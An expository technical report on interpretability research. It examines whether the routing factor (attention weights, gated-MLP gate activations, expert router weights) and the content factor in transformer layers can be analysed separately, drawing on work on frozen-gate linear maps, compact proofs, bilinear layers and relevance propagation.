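# Separating routing from content in attention, gated MLPs and mixture-of-experts layers

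## How attention, gated MLPs and expert layers multiply a selection by a signal

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind most current language models. It splits text into a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), represents each token as a vector (a long list of numbers), and passes these vectors through a stack of layers to score every possible next token. Attention layers move information from one token's position to another. Multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) sit between the attention layers and process each position on its own. Many large models replace the MLP with a mixture-of-experts layer, which contains many MLPs but runs only a few for each token.

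Attention, gated MLPs and expert layers all multiply two factors. The routing factor sets which pathways are active and how strongly, and the content factor is what those pathways carry. Interpretability researchers often study the two separately, for example by treating where an attention head attends and what it moves as different problems. It is not obvious that this works, partly because "separate" can mean several things.

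### The three layers in one notation

Each token position has a vector x, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the residual stream. A layer reads from the stream by multiplying x by a matrix, and writes to it by adding its result to x. At any depth, x is therefore the sum of the token's original vector and everything the earlier layers have added. Real models also rescale x before each layer reads it, and some add constant bias terms, but the formulas below omit both.

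An attention layer consists of several heads that work in parallel and each add their own output. For one head, the output at position i is

out_i = Σ_j A_ij W_O W_V x_j

where j runs over the positions up to and including i. The matrix W_V turns x_j into a shorter vector, the value vector, and W_O maps that back to the size of the stream. The attention weight A_ij is a single number for how much position i takes from position j. It comes from a comparison between a query, W_Q x_i, and a key, W_K x_j:

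A_ij = softmax over j of (W_Q x_i) · (W_K x_j) / √d

Here d is the dimension of the key vector. The softmax exponentiates the scores and divides each exponential by their sum, so the weights are positive and add up to 1. Elhage and colleagues group W_Q and W_K as the head's QK circuit, which determines where the head attends, and W_V and W_O as its OV circuit, which determines what information it moves.

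The MLP in most current models is a gated one called SwiGLU:

out = W_down ( silu(W_gate x) ⊙ W_up x )

The sign ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and silu(z) = z · σ(z), where σ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (Shazeer, 2020) introduced SwiGLU and compared eight MLP types of equal size and computation. After 524,288 training steps, SwiGLU reached a held-out log-perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 1.636, against 1.677 for the ordinary ReLU version. Shazeer offered no explanation for the result, attributing it to "divine benevolence". According to *Prox* (2026), a paper on speeding up these layers, SwiGLU is still the most widely adopted gated variant, used in models including Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral.

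Each entry of that product is a neuron, which *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) describes by three weight vectors, two for reading and one for writing. The gate branch computes p = w_gate · x, the up branch computes u = w_up · x, and the neuron adds silu(p) · u copies of its output vector to the stream. With p = 2 and u = −3, the gate activation silu(p) is about 1.76 and the neuron adds −5.28 copies, so it subtracts. A large gate activation can therefore produce a large addition or a large subtraction, depending on the sign of u. The silu curve also dips a little below zero when p is slightly negative, which flips the sign of u. "Gate" is therefore a loose term, since a gate activation, unlike an attention weight, can be negative and has no upper limit.

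The expert layer has the simplest formula:

out = Σ_e g_e(x) E_e(x), over the chosen experts e

A small linear layer, the router, scores all the experts for the current token and keeps the top few. Each E_e is an MLP, now usually a gated one, and g_e(x) is the weight on its output. In *Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2025) write all three kinds of layer as weighted sums of stored or computed vectors, using a shared notation much like this one.

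| Layer | Routing | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Attention head | A_ij, one number per pair of positions | W_O W_V x_j |
| Gated MLP | silu(W_gate x), one number per neuron | W_up x, which W_down then maps to the stream |
| Expert layer | g_e(x), one number per chosen expert | E_e(x) |

### ReLU as a gate on its own input

Older MLPs have only one input branch. They compute W_down relu(W_in x), where relu(z) keeps z if it is positive and returns zero otherwise. That looks like a layer without any gate, but the same function is also a product:

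relu(z) = 1[z > 0] · z

The first factor is a switch that equals 1 when z is positive and 0 otherwise. For z = 3 the product is 1 · 3, and for z = −3 it is 0 · (−3). The switch is the selection and z is the signal, so both come from the same number.

The smoother functions that replaced ReLU have this form too. Shazeer's paper gives GELU as z · Φ(z), where Φ is the cumulative normal curve, and Swish as z · σ(βz), which is silu when β = 1. In each case, a soft switch computed from z multiplies z. A gated neuron has the form φ(p) · u for some function φ, and a ReLU neuron is the special case where φ is the on/off step and p and u are the same number. SwiGLU adds a second set of reading weights, so p and u can differ.

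Because silu(p) is itself the product σ(p) · p, a SwiGLU neuron multiplies three factors, σ(p) · p · u, and the boundary between routing and content is a matter of choice. This report follows the usual convention of counting silu(p) as routing and u as content. Shazeer's comparison also included a "bilinear" layer with no activation function, whose neurons compute p · u. It did nearly as well as SwiGLU, with a log-perplexity of 1.648.

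### The word "value"

The literature uses "value" with different meanings. In attention, it is the value vector W_V x_j. In work on gated MLPs, it is often the up branch, which Ge, Yang and Nie (2026) call the "value branch" in *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* and Vicidomini (2026) calls the "value stream" in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) uses the word for both the value vector and the up branch, a few lines apart.

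The third meaning of "value" is older and comes from *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020), in which Geva, Schuster and colleagues treated the MLP as a lookup table. Each row of the first matrix is a "key" that matches some pattern in the text, and the corresponding row of the second matrix, the down-projection, is the "value" the layer then adds. In one of their examples, a key that responds to phrases about a period of time ending in "a" is paired with a value that favours "while" as the next word. A value in this sense is a set of weights that stays the same for every input, whereas the up branch produces a new number for every token. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) keeps Geva's usage.

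Zhong and colleagues also keep it, but they name the two input branches the opposite way from most people. They treat the silu branch as the one that matches against keys and call the plain linear branch the "gating term".

The term "routing" is also ambiguous. *SGA-Sparse* (2026), which looks for neurons a model can skip to save computation, calls both the gate activation and the up activation "routing signals". *Beyond Outliers* (2026), a paper on compressing model weights, classes W_gate as a "detector" along with the query and key weights. This matches the analogy between gates and attention patterns on which this subject is based, but the paper also classes W_up, the MLP's other input matrix, as a detector.

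From here on, "value vector" refers only to attention. The "up branch" is the linear half of a gated MLP, and a neuron's "output vector" is the fixed vector it writes. "Routing" in a gated MLP means silu(W_gate x).

### Features, circuits and the tools for studying them

A feature is a direction in a model's vector space that corresponds to something a person can recognise, such as Polish surnames. A circuit is a part of the model's computation that accounts for a particular behaviour. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things, which makes circuits harder to find than if each neuron stood for one feature.

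One response is to train a second network that represents the model's activity in units that are easier to interpret. A sparse autoencoder learns to rebuild a vector of activations from a large dictionary of features, only a few of which are active at a time. A transcoder instead takes an MLP's input and predicts the MLP's output. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) describes transcoders that turn the MLP's input x into unit activations z = relu(W_enc x + b_enc) and predict the output as W_dec z + b_dec. Training penalises the squared error of the prediction and, to keep most units at zero, the total size of z. In a blind inspection of 50 randomly chosen units of each kind, the researchers found a clear pattern in 41 from the transcoder and 38 from the autoencoder. A per-layer transcoder predicts the output of its own MLP, while a cross-layer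 one also predicts contributions to the outputs of all later MLPs, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) explains.

Neurons are still useful alongside these dictionaries. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) examined 13 published transcoders and found that around half of the active features in late layers closely match a single neuron of the original MLP.

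Patching is the standard way to test for cause. The researcher runs the model on one input, replaces an internal activation with the one recorded on another input, and sees how the output changes. This tests only that pair of inputs. Dunefsky and colleagues give the example of a patch showing that a Polish-surname feature before an MLP matters for some feature after it. The patch doesn't show whether an English-surname feature would have had the same effect, or whether the Polish one always does. With transcoders, they could split a connection between two features into the earlier feature's activation, which changes with the input, and a product of weights, which does not. When the connection runs through an attention head, the head's attention weight is another factor that changes with the input.

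The Jacobian is the matrix of all partial derivatives of a layer's outputs with respect to its inputs. It describes how the output responds to a very small change in the input x. For a linear map, the Jacobian is the map's own matrix, so multiplying it by x gives the output. For other functions, this product usually doesn't equal the output.

### Three senses in which the halves might separate

Can we study the routing and the content of these layers separately, then combine the results to explain what the layer does? Papers often describe them as "separable" or "independent" without specifying what kind of independence they mean. The labels used here for the kinds of independence (algebraic, informational and causal) are this report's own.

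**Algebraic separation** means that once the routing stays fixed, the rest is a linear map. Elhage and colleagues describe it as a thought experiment. Run an attention-only model once and record every attention weight. Then run it again with those recorded weights forced into place, whatever the input. The model's output scores are now a linear function of the tokens. For a gated MLP the same move uses the gate activations from one input, x₀:

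out = W_down diag( silu(W_gate x₀) ) W_up x

The gate has become a constant diagonal matrix, and three matrices in a row make one matrix. This is frozen routing.

The ordinary derivative of the single neuron from earlier has two terms, silu(p) w_up + silu′(p) u w_gate, because changing x changes both branches. Multiplying this derivative by x gives the correct activation, silu(p) · u, plus an unwanted term, silu′(p) · p · u. For p = 2 and u = −3, the total is −11.83, while the correct activation is −5.28. Holding the gate constant removes the second term, so the product equals the activation exactly. A ReLU neuron without a bias gives the exact activation without this step, because its switch is constant on either side of zero and contributes nothing to the derivative.

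Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, froze the attention weights, the nonlinear part of each MLP and the rescaling factors in language models of up to 70 billion parameters. This turned the whole model into a linear map that reproduced its output vector with a relative error of about one in a million at standard precision. Each map works only for the input sequence it was computed from. Making an expert layer linear requires freezing the router and, if the experts are gated MLPs, their gates as well.

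**Informational separation** concerns how much the routing, such as the attention weights or the list of chosen experts, reveals about the content. In the strict version, routing and content are statistically independent across inputs. In a looser version, a probe (a simple classifier trained on the routing) cannot recover a particular fact about the content better than chance.

A selection and a signal can be separate factors in the algebra without carrying separate information, as the ReLU neuron shows. With its switch frozen, the neuron is linear, yet z determines the switch, and the switch reveals the sign of z. The formula for a gated neuron forces no such link, since p and u have their own weights. But both read the same x, so how far they overlap depends on training. Gerstner and Schütze found many neurons whose two reading vectors are nearly at right angles but still seem to represent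 the same concept, a pattern they call "double checking". The angle between the vectors may therefore not be enough to show whether p and u carry separate information.

**Causal separation** means that one can change one factor without changing the other, and that the output changes as the split predicts. Vicidomini's study illustrates such a test. It used pairs of sentences that differ in one word, one true and one false ("The Sun is a star", "The Sun is a planet"), and measured how well a simple readout of the residual stream could tell them apart. Vicidomini then replaced the activations of one branch of the MLP with their average over the two sentences, so that this branch no longer distinguished true from false, and left the other branch running. Averaging the gate before the silu function instead of after it reversed the sign of the result, because the silu of an average differs from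 the average of the silus.

Anyone with access to the model's internals can always overwrite one factor at the point of multiplication. Changing one factor without the other is harder further upstream, because a change to the residual stream reaches every matrix that reads from it, on both sides of the product. Heads also feed into one another, which Elhage and colleagues call composition. They distinguish Q-, K- and V-composition by whether an earlier component's output enters a later head through its queries, keys or value vectors. The first head's content helps set the second head's routing when it enters through the queries or keys.

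It also matters whether the gate is changed before or after training. Ge and colleagues trained small models with a gate that falls back to zero for large inputs instead of rising without limit, and their loss was within about 0.1% of SwiGLU's. But when they removed the gate's response to large positive inputs from SwiGLU models that were already trained, the loss of the 30-million-parameter models rose from about 3.55 to about 4.51.

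## The view that routing and content can be read separately

For attention heads, the case for reading routing and content separately follows almost directly from the formula. Elhage and colleagues call the choice of which tokens to read from "completely separable" from what the head reads and writes. If the vectors of all positions are stacked into a table with one row per position, the attention pattern (the full grid of weights A_ij) mixes the rows, and the product W_O W_V changes each row by itself. The two operations multiply the table on different sides, so they can happen in either order.

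The harder question is how far this carries over to deeper models, and to layers other than attention.

### Paths through an attention-only model

In a model with one attention layer and no MLPs, both halves of a head become lookup tables that can be computed from the weights alone. One table gives the attention score between every pair of tokens. The other gives how much attending to each token raises or lowers the score of every possible next token. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each table has around 2.5 billion entries, but Elhage and colleagues could still work out what the heads do by searching for large entries. By a summary measure based on the second table's eigenvalues, 10 of the 12 heads in one such model mostly copy, meaning that attending to a token makes the same token more likely to come next.

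The separate tables also explain a kind of mistake. Suppose a head helps the model complete "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". The first table makes both "in" and "at" attend to "keep", and the second makes "keep" raise the scores of both "mind" and "bay". The second table's output doesn't depend on which word is attending, so the head must also raise the scores of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues found many such pairs in the weights of their models, though they didn't measure how much the errors reduce prediction accuracy. This is good evidence for the view, since a head that could combine routing and content more flexibly wouldn't have to make these errors.

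With two layers, the second head reads a stream that the first has already changed. Write M₁ for the product W_O W_V of a head in the first layer, M₂ for that of a head in the second, and A¹ and A² for their attention patterns. After the first head, the stream at position j is

x_j + Σ_k A¹_jk M₁ x_k

If the second head's pattern is fixed, the head is linear, so it acts on each part of this sum separately. The stream at position i becomes

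x_i + Σ_j A¹_ij M₁ x_j + Σ_j A²_ij M₂ x_j + Σ_k (A²A¹)_ik M₂M₁ x_k

Each term corresponds to a path through the model. Information can skip both heads, pass through only the first or only the second, or pass through both. For the path through both, the weight (A²A¹)_ik sums the contributions of every route from k to i through an intermediate position j. If the second head at position i gives j a weight of 0.5, and the first head at position j gives k a weight of 0.8, the route through j contributes 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4.

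Routing and content stay separate in the two-head path because attention patterns multiply only with each other, as do weight matrices. The result has the same form as a single head, and Elhage and colleagues call it a virtual attention head. For example, two heads that each attend to the previous token combine into a virtual head that attends two tokens back. This is called V-composition, and it keeps routing and content separate through any number of layers, but the number of paths grows quickly. Two layers with 12 heads each have 24 single-head paths and 144 two-head paths, besides the direct one.

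Some of those paths may not matter. To measure how much the two-head paths contribute, Elhage and colleagues recorded a two-layer model's attention patterns and reused them in every later run. They then ran the model without adding any head's output to the stream, so that each head read only the original tokens, and saved what the heads produced. In another run, they replaced the heads' usual outputs to the stream with the saved ones, which left only the direct and single-head paths. The loss in that run was close to the full model's. So when the attention patterns are fixed, researchers can read most of what the model does one head at a time.

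That experiment doesn't measure the effect of Q- and K-composition, because it holds the attention patterns fixed. The most interesting behaviour in the same kind of model depends on K-composition. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. This requires a first-layer head that attends to the previous token and writes information about it into the residual stream. The induction head's keys include this information, so the key at position j describes the token at j − 1. If that token matches the current one, the induction head attends to j, so the content written by the first head helps determine the second head's routing.

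Freezing the induction head's attention pattern records where the head attended but doesn't explain why. Elhage and colleagues also expand the attention scores into paths, with one pattern of movement on the query side and another on the key side. But a softmax converts those scores into attention weights, so the weights are not a simple sum over paths. Attribution graphs, a later method for tracing features through a model, also don't explain why heads attended where they did when attention is held fixed.

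### A proof built from separate readings

Reading two tables and giving a plausible explanation of them is a fairly weak test. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) uses a harder test, in which the readings must help prove a minimum accuracy for a model across all possible inputs.

Their models are trained to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each has one attention layer with one head, and no MLP. The researchers trained 151 of them from different random starting points and reached an average accuracy of 0.9992. They examined the QK circuit and the OV circuit independently.

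For the QK circuit, they built the table of attention scores between every query token and every key token and took its singular value decomposition. This method writes a matrix as a sum of patterns, each the product of one column and one row, and the singular values give their sizes. The largest singular value was about 7,800 and the second largest about 13, so one pattern accounts for nearly the whole table. This pattern is almost constant across query tokens, so it hardly matters which number is the query, but it rises steadily with the size of the key number. Raising the key number by one adds about 1.24 to its score, which multiplies the attention it gets by roughly 3.4.

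In the OV circuit, attending to a number raises that number's score more than any other number's, except for numbers below about 7. The exceptions rarely matter, since the largest of four random numbers is that small in only about 0.01% of sequences. So the head attends most to the largest number and copies what it attends to. The order of the numbers has almost no effect, since removing the position-dependent part of the attention scores changed the average accuracy only from 0.9992 to 0.9993.

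Gross and colleagues then turned these readings into proofs of different lengths. The longest simply runs the model on all 16.8 million sequences.

| Proof | What it uses | Approximate operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Nothing about the inside of the model | 2⁴⁷ | 0.9992 |
| Cubic | The split into QK circuit, OV circuit and direct path | 2²⁵ | 0.953 |
| Sub-cubic | The split and the readings of each part | 2²¹ | 0.702 |

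The cubic proof relies on the way a head averages over positions. Gross and colleagues show that it is enough to check sequences with at most three distinct numbers: the largest, the last and one other. If the model is right on every such sequence that can be made from a longer mixture, it is right on the mixture too. In the sub-cubic proof, they group all numbers well below the maximum and assume the worst OV effect among them, which they can do because attention depends mainly on the size of the key token.

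These figures are guaranteed minimums, and the true accuracy is 0.9992 throughout. The difference consists of sequences that the model gets right but the shorter proof can't certify. Some of the loss comes from approximation. For proofs that replace the QK table with its single largest pattern, the guarantee tended to be tighter on models where that pattern dominated more and so represented the routing more faithfully.

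I would expect few better examples for this view, but the favourable setting matters.

A one-layer model has no composition, so one head's content can't alter another head's routing. Even here, the researchers found no shorter way to bound the OV half's behaviour than multiplying out its matrices. They also tried simplifying each of the matrices behind the QK table before multiplying them. The actual errors were small, but a proof has to allow for the worst way they could combine, which made the guarantee worthless. Both problems would probably be worse in a deep model.

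### Freezing a complete language model

Attention-only models leave out MLPs and normalisation, the rescaling step before each layer. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (Golden, 2025), the revised version of the work on frozen language models described earlier, covers both. Its method works because each nonlinear operation in these language models has the form A(x) · x, where x is the input and A(x) is a matrix that depends on it.

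Golden uses the software that normally computes derivatives for training. Its "detach" command makes the software treat a chosen number as a constant when it takes a derivative, without changing the model's output. Golden applies it in three places:

| Operation | Detached (held constant) | Left variable |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation, x / √var(x) | √var(x) | x |
| Attention | The softmax weights | W_V x |
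| SwiGLU | silu(W_gate x) | W_up x |

The remaining operations are all matrix multiplications or additions, so the whole model reduces to one matrix per input token. Golden calls this set of matrices the detached Jacobian. Multiplying each token's starting vector by its matrix and adding up the results gives the model's output vector. The models must also have no constant bias terms, because these would leave a remainder that no matrix could reproduce from the input.

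The ordinary Jacobian fails this test. Multiplying a function's Jacobian by its input returns the output only if scaling the input scales the output by the same factor, a property called homogeneity of order 1. A ReLU network without biases has this property, but a transformer does not. In normalisation, the simplest case, doubling x also doubles √var(x), so the normalised vector stays the same. Its derivative in the direction of x is therefore zero, and the ordinary Jacobian times x gives zero whatever the output is. With √var(x) detached, the product gives the correct vector.

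Golden compared the ordinary and detached Jacobians on the input "The bridge out of Marin is the". For Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 14B, the ordinary Jacobian's reconstruction was far from the model's output, while the detached Jacobian's matched it with a relative error below 10⁻¹³ in double precision. The error was about 10⁻⁶ in Golden's first version, which used single precision, and about 10⁻³ in half precision. The linear map itself appears to be exact, because the error shrinks in step with the precision, as it would if it came only from rounding.

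The main tests covered the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, up to Qwen 3 14B, with further checks on Phi 4, OLMo 2, a Mistral model and a DeepSeek model. The 70-billion-parameter model in the first version was a compressed copy of Llama 3.3. All of these are dense models, so the results don't cover expert layers.

The algebra guarantees the tiny errors, so they confirm that Golden detached every nonlinear part but are not evidence about how the models work. The method's usefulness depends on what we can learn from the matrices. Golden found that, over 100 short phrases, the matrix for the first token had an average stable rank of 1.01 in Qwen 3 4B and 1.06 in Llama 3.2 3B. Stable rank measures how many directions carry most of a matrix's effect, so a single direction dominates these matrices. Many of the leading directions also correspond to sensible words. Qwen 3 14B continues the bridge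 sentence with "only". Its directions decode to nothing intelligible in early layers, but from about layer 25 they decode to words such as "bridge", "highway" and "exit", with "only" becoming prominent in later layers.

Golden also took a frozen map from a middle layer while the model processed "The Golden Gate", applied it to the starting vectors of a new sentence, and blended the result into that layer's normal activations. Qwen 3 8B then continued "Here is a painting of the" with the Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco, and Gemma 3 12B produced a Broadway show called "The Golden Gate Bridge Bridge". Golden takes this as a sign that the map captures real semantic content. But the pilot has only one example from each of three models, and a map dominated by a few directions would push almost any sentence towards the same concept, so the result doesn't show that the frozen map processes the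 new sentence correctly.

A map computed for one input generally won't be correct for another. Golden describes the models as "pointwise" linear because the correct map can be very different even a short distance from the original input. Golden suggests that this may matter little in practice, because real inputs are made of tokens and most nearby points don't correspond to any text. That addresses concerns about small changes to the input, but not about replacing one word with another. To find out what the model would have done with a different word, a researcher has to run it again and compute a new set of matrices, which takes about 10 seconds for eight tokens on Llama 3.2 3B.

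### What a frozen gate gets right and wrong

A neuron with two inputs illustrates the difference between reproducing an output and predicting a change. Suppose it computes relu(x₁) · x₂, where x₁ controls the gate and x₂ is the content. At x = (2, 1) the output is 2. Freezing the gate at 2 turns the neuron into the linear function 2x₂. The last column below estimates the new output from the old one using the ordinary derivatives at (2, 1), which are 1 for x₁ and 2 for x₂.

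| Input | True output | Frozen gate | Estimate from the derivative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, (2, 1) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| x₂ raised to 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| x₁ raised to 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Both doubled, (4, 2) | 8 | 4 | 6 |

The frozen version is right when only the content changes, but it completely misses the effect of changing x₁. Doubling both inputs multiplies the true output by four, since both factors double, but it only doubles the frozen version's output.

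The derivative is more accurate for changes to a single input, but multiplying it by the input gives 4, twice the true output, because both factors get full credit. The frozen map gives all the credit to x₂ and none to x₁. That may suit a researcher asking what passed through an open gate, but x₁ still matters, because setting it to zero would make the output zero.

With an ordinary ReLU neuron, the frozen map and the derivative agree. For relu(x₁ − x₂) at the same point, (2, 1), the switch is on, so the frozen neuron computes x₁ − x₂ and outputs 1. If x₁ rises to 3, or if both inputs double, the frozen and true neurons both output 2. The switch adds nothing to the derivative, so the frozen map is wrong only when the switch flips. At (2, 3), the true output is 0 and the frozen neuron gives −1. In a network of such neurons, the frozen map and the true Jacobian are the same matrix throughout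 each region of input space where the pattern of switches is fixed.

A SwiGLU gate has no such regions because its activation, silu(p), changes with p everywhere except at one point where the curve is flat. The frozen map therefore omits the term silu′(p) · u · w_gate from the derivative.

Attention weights also vary continuously. If the attention scores at position i change by small amounts Δs_ij, the head's output changes by approximately

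Σ_j A_ij Δs_ij W_O W_V (x_j − x̄_i)

where x̄_i = Σ_k A_ik x_k is the weighted average of the vectors the head is reading. Freezing the pattern drops this term. How much that matters depends on the head. If nearly all the attention falls on one position, x_j for that position is almost equal to x̄_i and the term nearly vanishes. The same happens if all the attended positions hold similar vectors. A head that divides its attention between positions with very different content has a much larger missing term. Frozen attention may therefore be a reasonable guide to small changes for sharply focused heads and a poor one for others, even though it reproduces the original output exactly for both.

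### Networks with separate weights for gates and content

Some researchers have given the two roles of a ReLU neuron separate weights. Fiat, Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2019), in *Decoupling Gating from Linearity*, define a GaLU neuron as

1[u · x ≥ 0] · (w · x)

where u sets the switch and w computes the signal. Gradient descent can't train u, because a small change to it almost never flips the switch. They therefore choose the switches at random and keep them fixed. A network with one hidden layer then becomes linear in its trainable weights, which makes it much easier to analyse. For m random examples in d dimensions, Fiat and colleagues prove that roughly m/d neurons are enough to memorise them, up to logarithmic factors. The best result they knew of for ReLU networks required about m²/d.

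In the experiments, ReLU networks did slightly better than GaLU networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, two standard sets of small images. When the networks had too few neurons to memorise random data, a GaLU network needed about twice as many neurons to match a ReLU network. Learned switches that share their weights with the signal have some advantage, but random switches perform surprisingly close to them on these simple tasks.

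Deeper ReLU networks have a path expansion much like the one for attention. Lakshminarayanan and Singh (2020), in *Deep Gated Networks*, write the output as a sum over every path from an input to the output:

output = Σ_p x(p) · A(x, p) · v(p)

Here x(p) is the input value where path p starts, A(x, p) is the product of the switches along it, and v(p) is the product of its weights. In a network without bias terms, x and 2x produce the same switches, so the output for 2x is exactly twice the output for x, and the network cannot, for example, output 1 for x and −1 for 2x.

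In an ordinary ReLU network, the same weights determine both the switches and the path weights. *Neural Path Features and Neural Path Kernel* (Lakshminarayanan and Singh, 2020) separates them by using two networks of the same shape, one supplying only the switches and the other only the path weights. This arrangement still generalised well on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs.

Lakshminarayanan and Singh also froze switches from different stages of training and trained new weights for each set. With switches from late in training, the new weights generalised as well as a standard ReLU network, but they did worse with switches from early in training. They concluded that the gates store almost all of what the network learns.

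This partly supports studying routing and content separately, since the learned routing stayed useful when the original weights were gone. But it also complicates the usual practice of freezing the routing and then analysing the content, because most of what these networks learn is in the routing. The networks are small image classifiers with on/off switches, so the same may not be true of SwiGLU layers in language models.

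## The view that the division is a bookkeeping choice

Freezing a gate requires deciding which factor is the gate. Since g · u equals u · g, the multiplication itself doesn't determine this. On a sceptical view, "routing" and "content" are therefore just labels that researchers attach to the factors for convenience. The labels already vary. Zhong and colleagues, who read the MLP as a key-value memory, call the plain linear branch the gating term.

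### A layer with interchangeable branches

The view is right for the bilinear layer in Shazeer's comparison, whose neurons compute p · u with no activation function. Swapping the two input matrices leaves every output unchanged, so the function doesn't determine which matrix is the gate.

Sharkey (2023), in *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability*, describes one branch as a "modifier vector" that adjusts the output of the other. The description works equally well with the branches exchanged, but Sharkey's mathematics doesn't require a choice. Suppose the input is a sum of features, with amount a_i of each feature in direction d_i. Then a neuron computes

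p · u = Σ_i Σ_j a_i a_j (w_gate · d_i)(w_up · d_j)

This is a sum over pairs of features. Two active features give four terms, one for each feature paired with itself and two for the features paired with each other. A ReLU neuron has no such expansion because its modifier, the on/off switch, depends on all the active features at once.

Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, go a step further and remove the distinction between the branches. They write the neuron as xᵀMx, where M = w_gate w_upᵀ is a table with one entry for every pair of input dimensions. Any such table is the sum of a symmetric part, S = (M + Mᵀ)/2, and an antisymmetric part, K = (M − Mᵀ)/2. Since Kᵀ = −K, and a single number equals its own transpose,

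xᵀKx = (xᵀKx)ᵀ = xᵀKᵀx = −xᵀKx

so xᵀKx is zero for every input. Swapping the branches turns M into Mᵀ, which keeps S the same and reverses the sign of K. The only part of M that records which branch is which therefore never affects the output.

To explain how a layer writes in some chosen output direction, Pearce and colleagues add up the symmetric parts of all the neurons, each weighted by how strongly it writes in that direction. The eigenvectors v_k and eigenvalues λ_k of the resulting matrix give the layer's output in that direction as

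Σ_k λ_k (v_k · x)²

For a single neuron whose two reading vectors have the same length, the eigenvectors point along their sum and their difference, and the formula reduces to

p · u = ( (p + u)² − (p − u)² ) / 4

With p = 2 and u = −3, ((p + u)² − (p − u)²)/4 is (1 − 25)/4 = −6, which equals pu. Neither square is the gate or the content. Even the number of gates can depend on the description, because (x₁ + x₂)(x₁ − x₂) equals x₁² − x₂². The left side is one neuron with two different branches, and the right side is two neurons that each multiply a number by itself.

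Pearce and colleagues applied the method to a six-layer bilinear language model trained on children's stories. One output feature activates on words like "not" and "never" and makes positive words such as "good" more likely to follow. The largest entries in its matrix pair negation features with features that promote negative words such as "bad". Neither kind of feature has much effect without the other. The symmetric matrix has just one number for each pair, so it gives no basis for calling "not" the switch and "bad" the signal.

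Two eigenvectors, with eigenvalues of 0.62 and −0.66, dominate this matrix. An estimate based on those two had a correlation of 0.66 with the feature's activation when the feature was active. Pearce and colleagues say they cherry-picked this circuit, but they also tested features in three language models. Most of those features had a correlation above 0.75 with a two-eigenvector estimate. But the result depends heavily on how the researchers obtain the features. In one model, training the sparse autoencoder 16 times longer raised the average correlation from 0.17 to 0.59, while its reconstruction error barely changed.

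### Dividing the credit for a change

Suppose a gate g rises from 1 to 3 while its content u rises from 2 to 4, so their product rises from 2 to 12. How much of that increase of 10 is due to the gate?

One answer changes the factors in order. If g changes first, the product goes from 2 to 6 and then to 12, so the gate gets 4 and the content 6. If u changes first, the product goes from 2 to 4 and then to 12, so the gate gets 8 and the content 2. The symmetric identity avoids choosing an order by multiplying each factor's change by the other's average value:

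Δ(g · u) = ū Δg + ḡ Δu

Here ū = 3 and ḡ = 2, so the gate gets 3 × 2 = 6 and the content gets 2 × 2 = 4. These are also the averages of the two ordered answers. Another option measures each factor's effect from the starting point and reports the rest as an interaction:

Δ(g · u) = u₀ Δg + g₀ Δu + Δg Δu

| Method | Gate | Content | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the gate first | 4 | 6 | none |
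| Change the content first | 8 | 2 | none |
| Symmetric identity | 6 | 4 | none |
| Measure from the starting point | 4 | 2 | 4 |

Each row adds up to 10, so the arithmetic gives no reason to prefer one over another. Researchers have applied the symmetric identity to real models, but a result such as "60% of the change came from the gate" depends on choosing that identity.

The choice of convention doesn't affect the result of a particular intervention. If the gate had stayed at 1 while the content rose to 4, the product would have been 4 under any convention. The conventions differ only in how they divide the joint change between the gate and the content.

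### Passing relevance through a product

Layer-wise relevance propagation turns such a convention into an algorithm. It starts with a model's output score and distributes it backwards, layer by layer, until each input token has a share, called its relevance. In a linear layer, each input receives relevance in proportion to its contribution, but a product needs a separate rule.

The rule that gives all the relevance to the signal and none to the gate comes from work on LSTMs, an older type of network that processes text one step at a time and uses gates to control its memory. *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* (2019) describes the rule, and *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (2019) justifies it on the grounds that the designers of LSTMs meant gates to control the flow of information, not to be information themselves. The second paper also compares rules that split relevance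 between the gate and the signal, either equally or in proportion to their values.

The disagreement continues in research on transformers. CP-LRP gives all the relevance of an attention head to the value vectors, while AttnLRP gives half to the value vectors and half to the attention weights. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) prove in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* that the CP-LRP rule is equivalent to detaching the attention weights and multiplying the resulting derivative by the input. Golden does the same to attention, so Golden's frozen maps also give all the credit to the content.

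The half rule has a simple implementation too. *MambaLRP* (2024) uses it for Mamba, a sequence model whose blocks multiply a signal by a SiLU gate. Once both factors are treated as locally linear, the ordinary derivative times the input gives twice the output, as it did for relu(x₁) · x₂. MambaLRP corrects this by holding half of the product constant. As the paper notes, it could instead have held one whole factor constant, which would also have restored the correct total.

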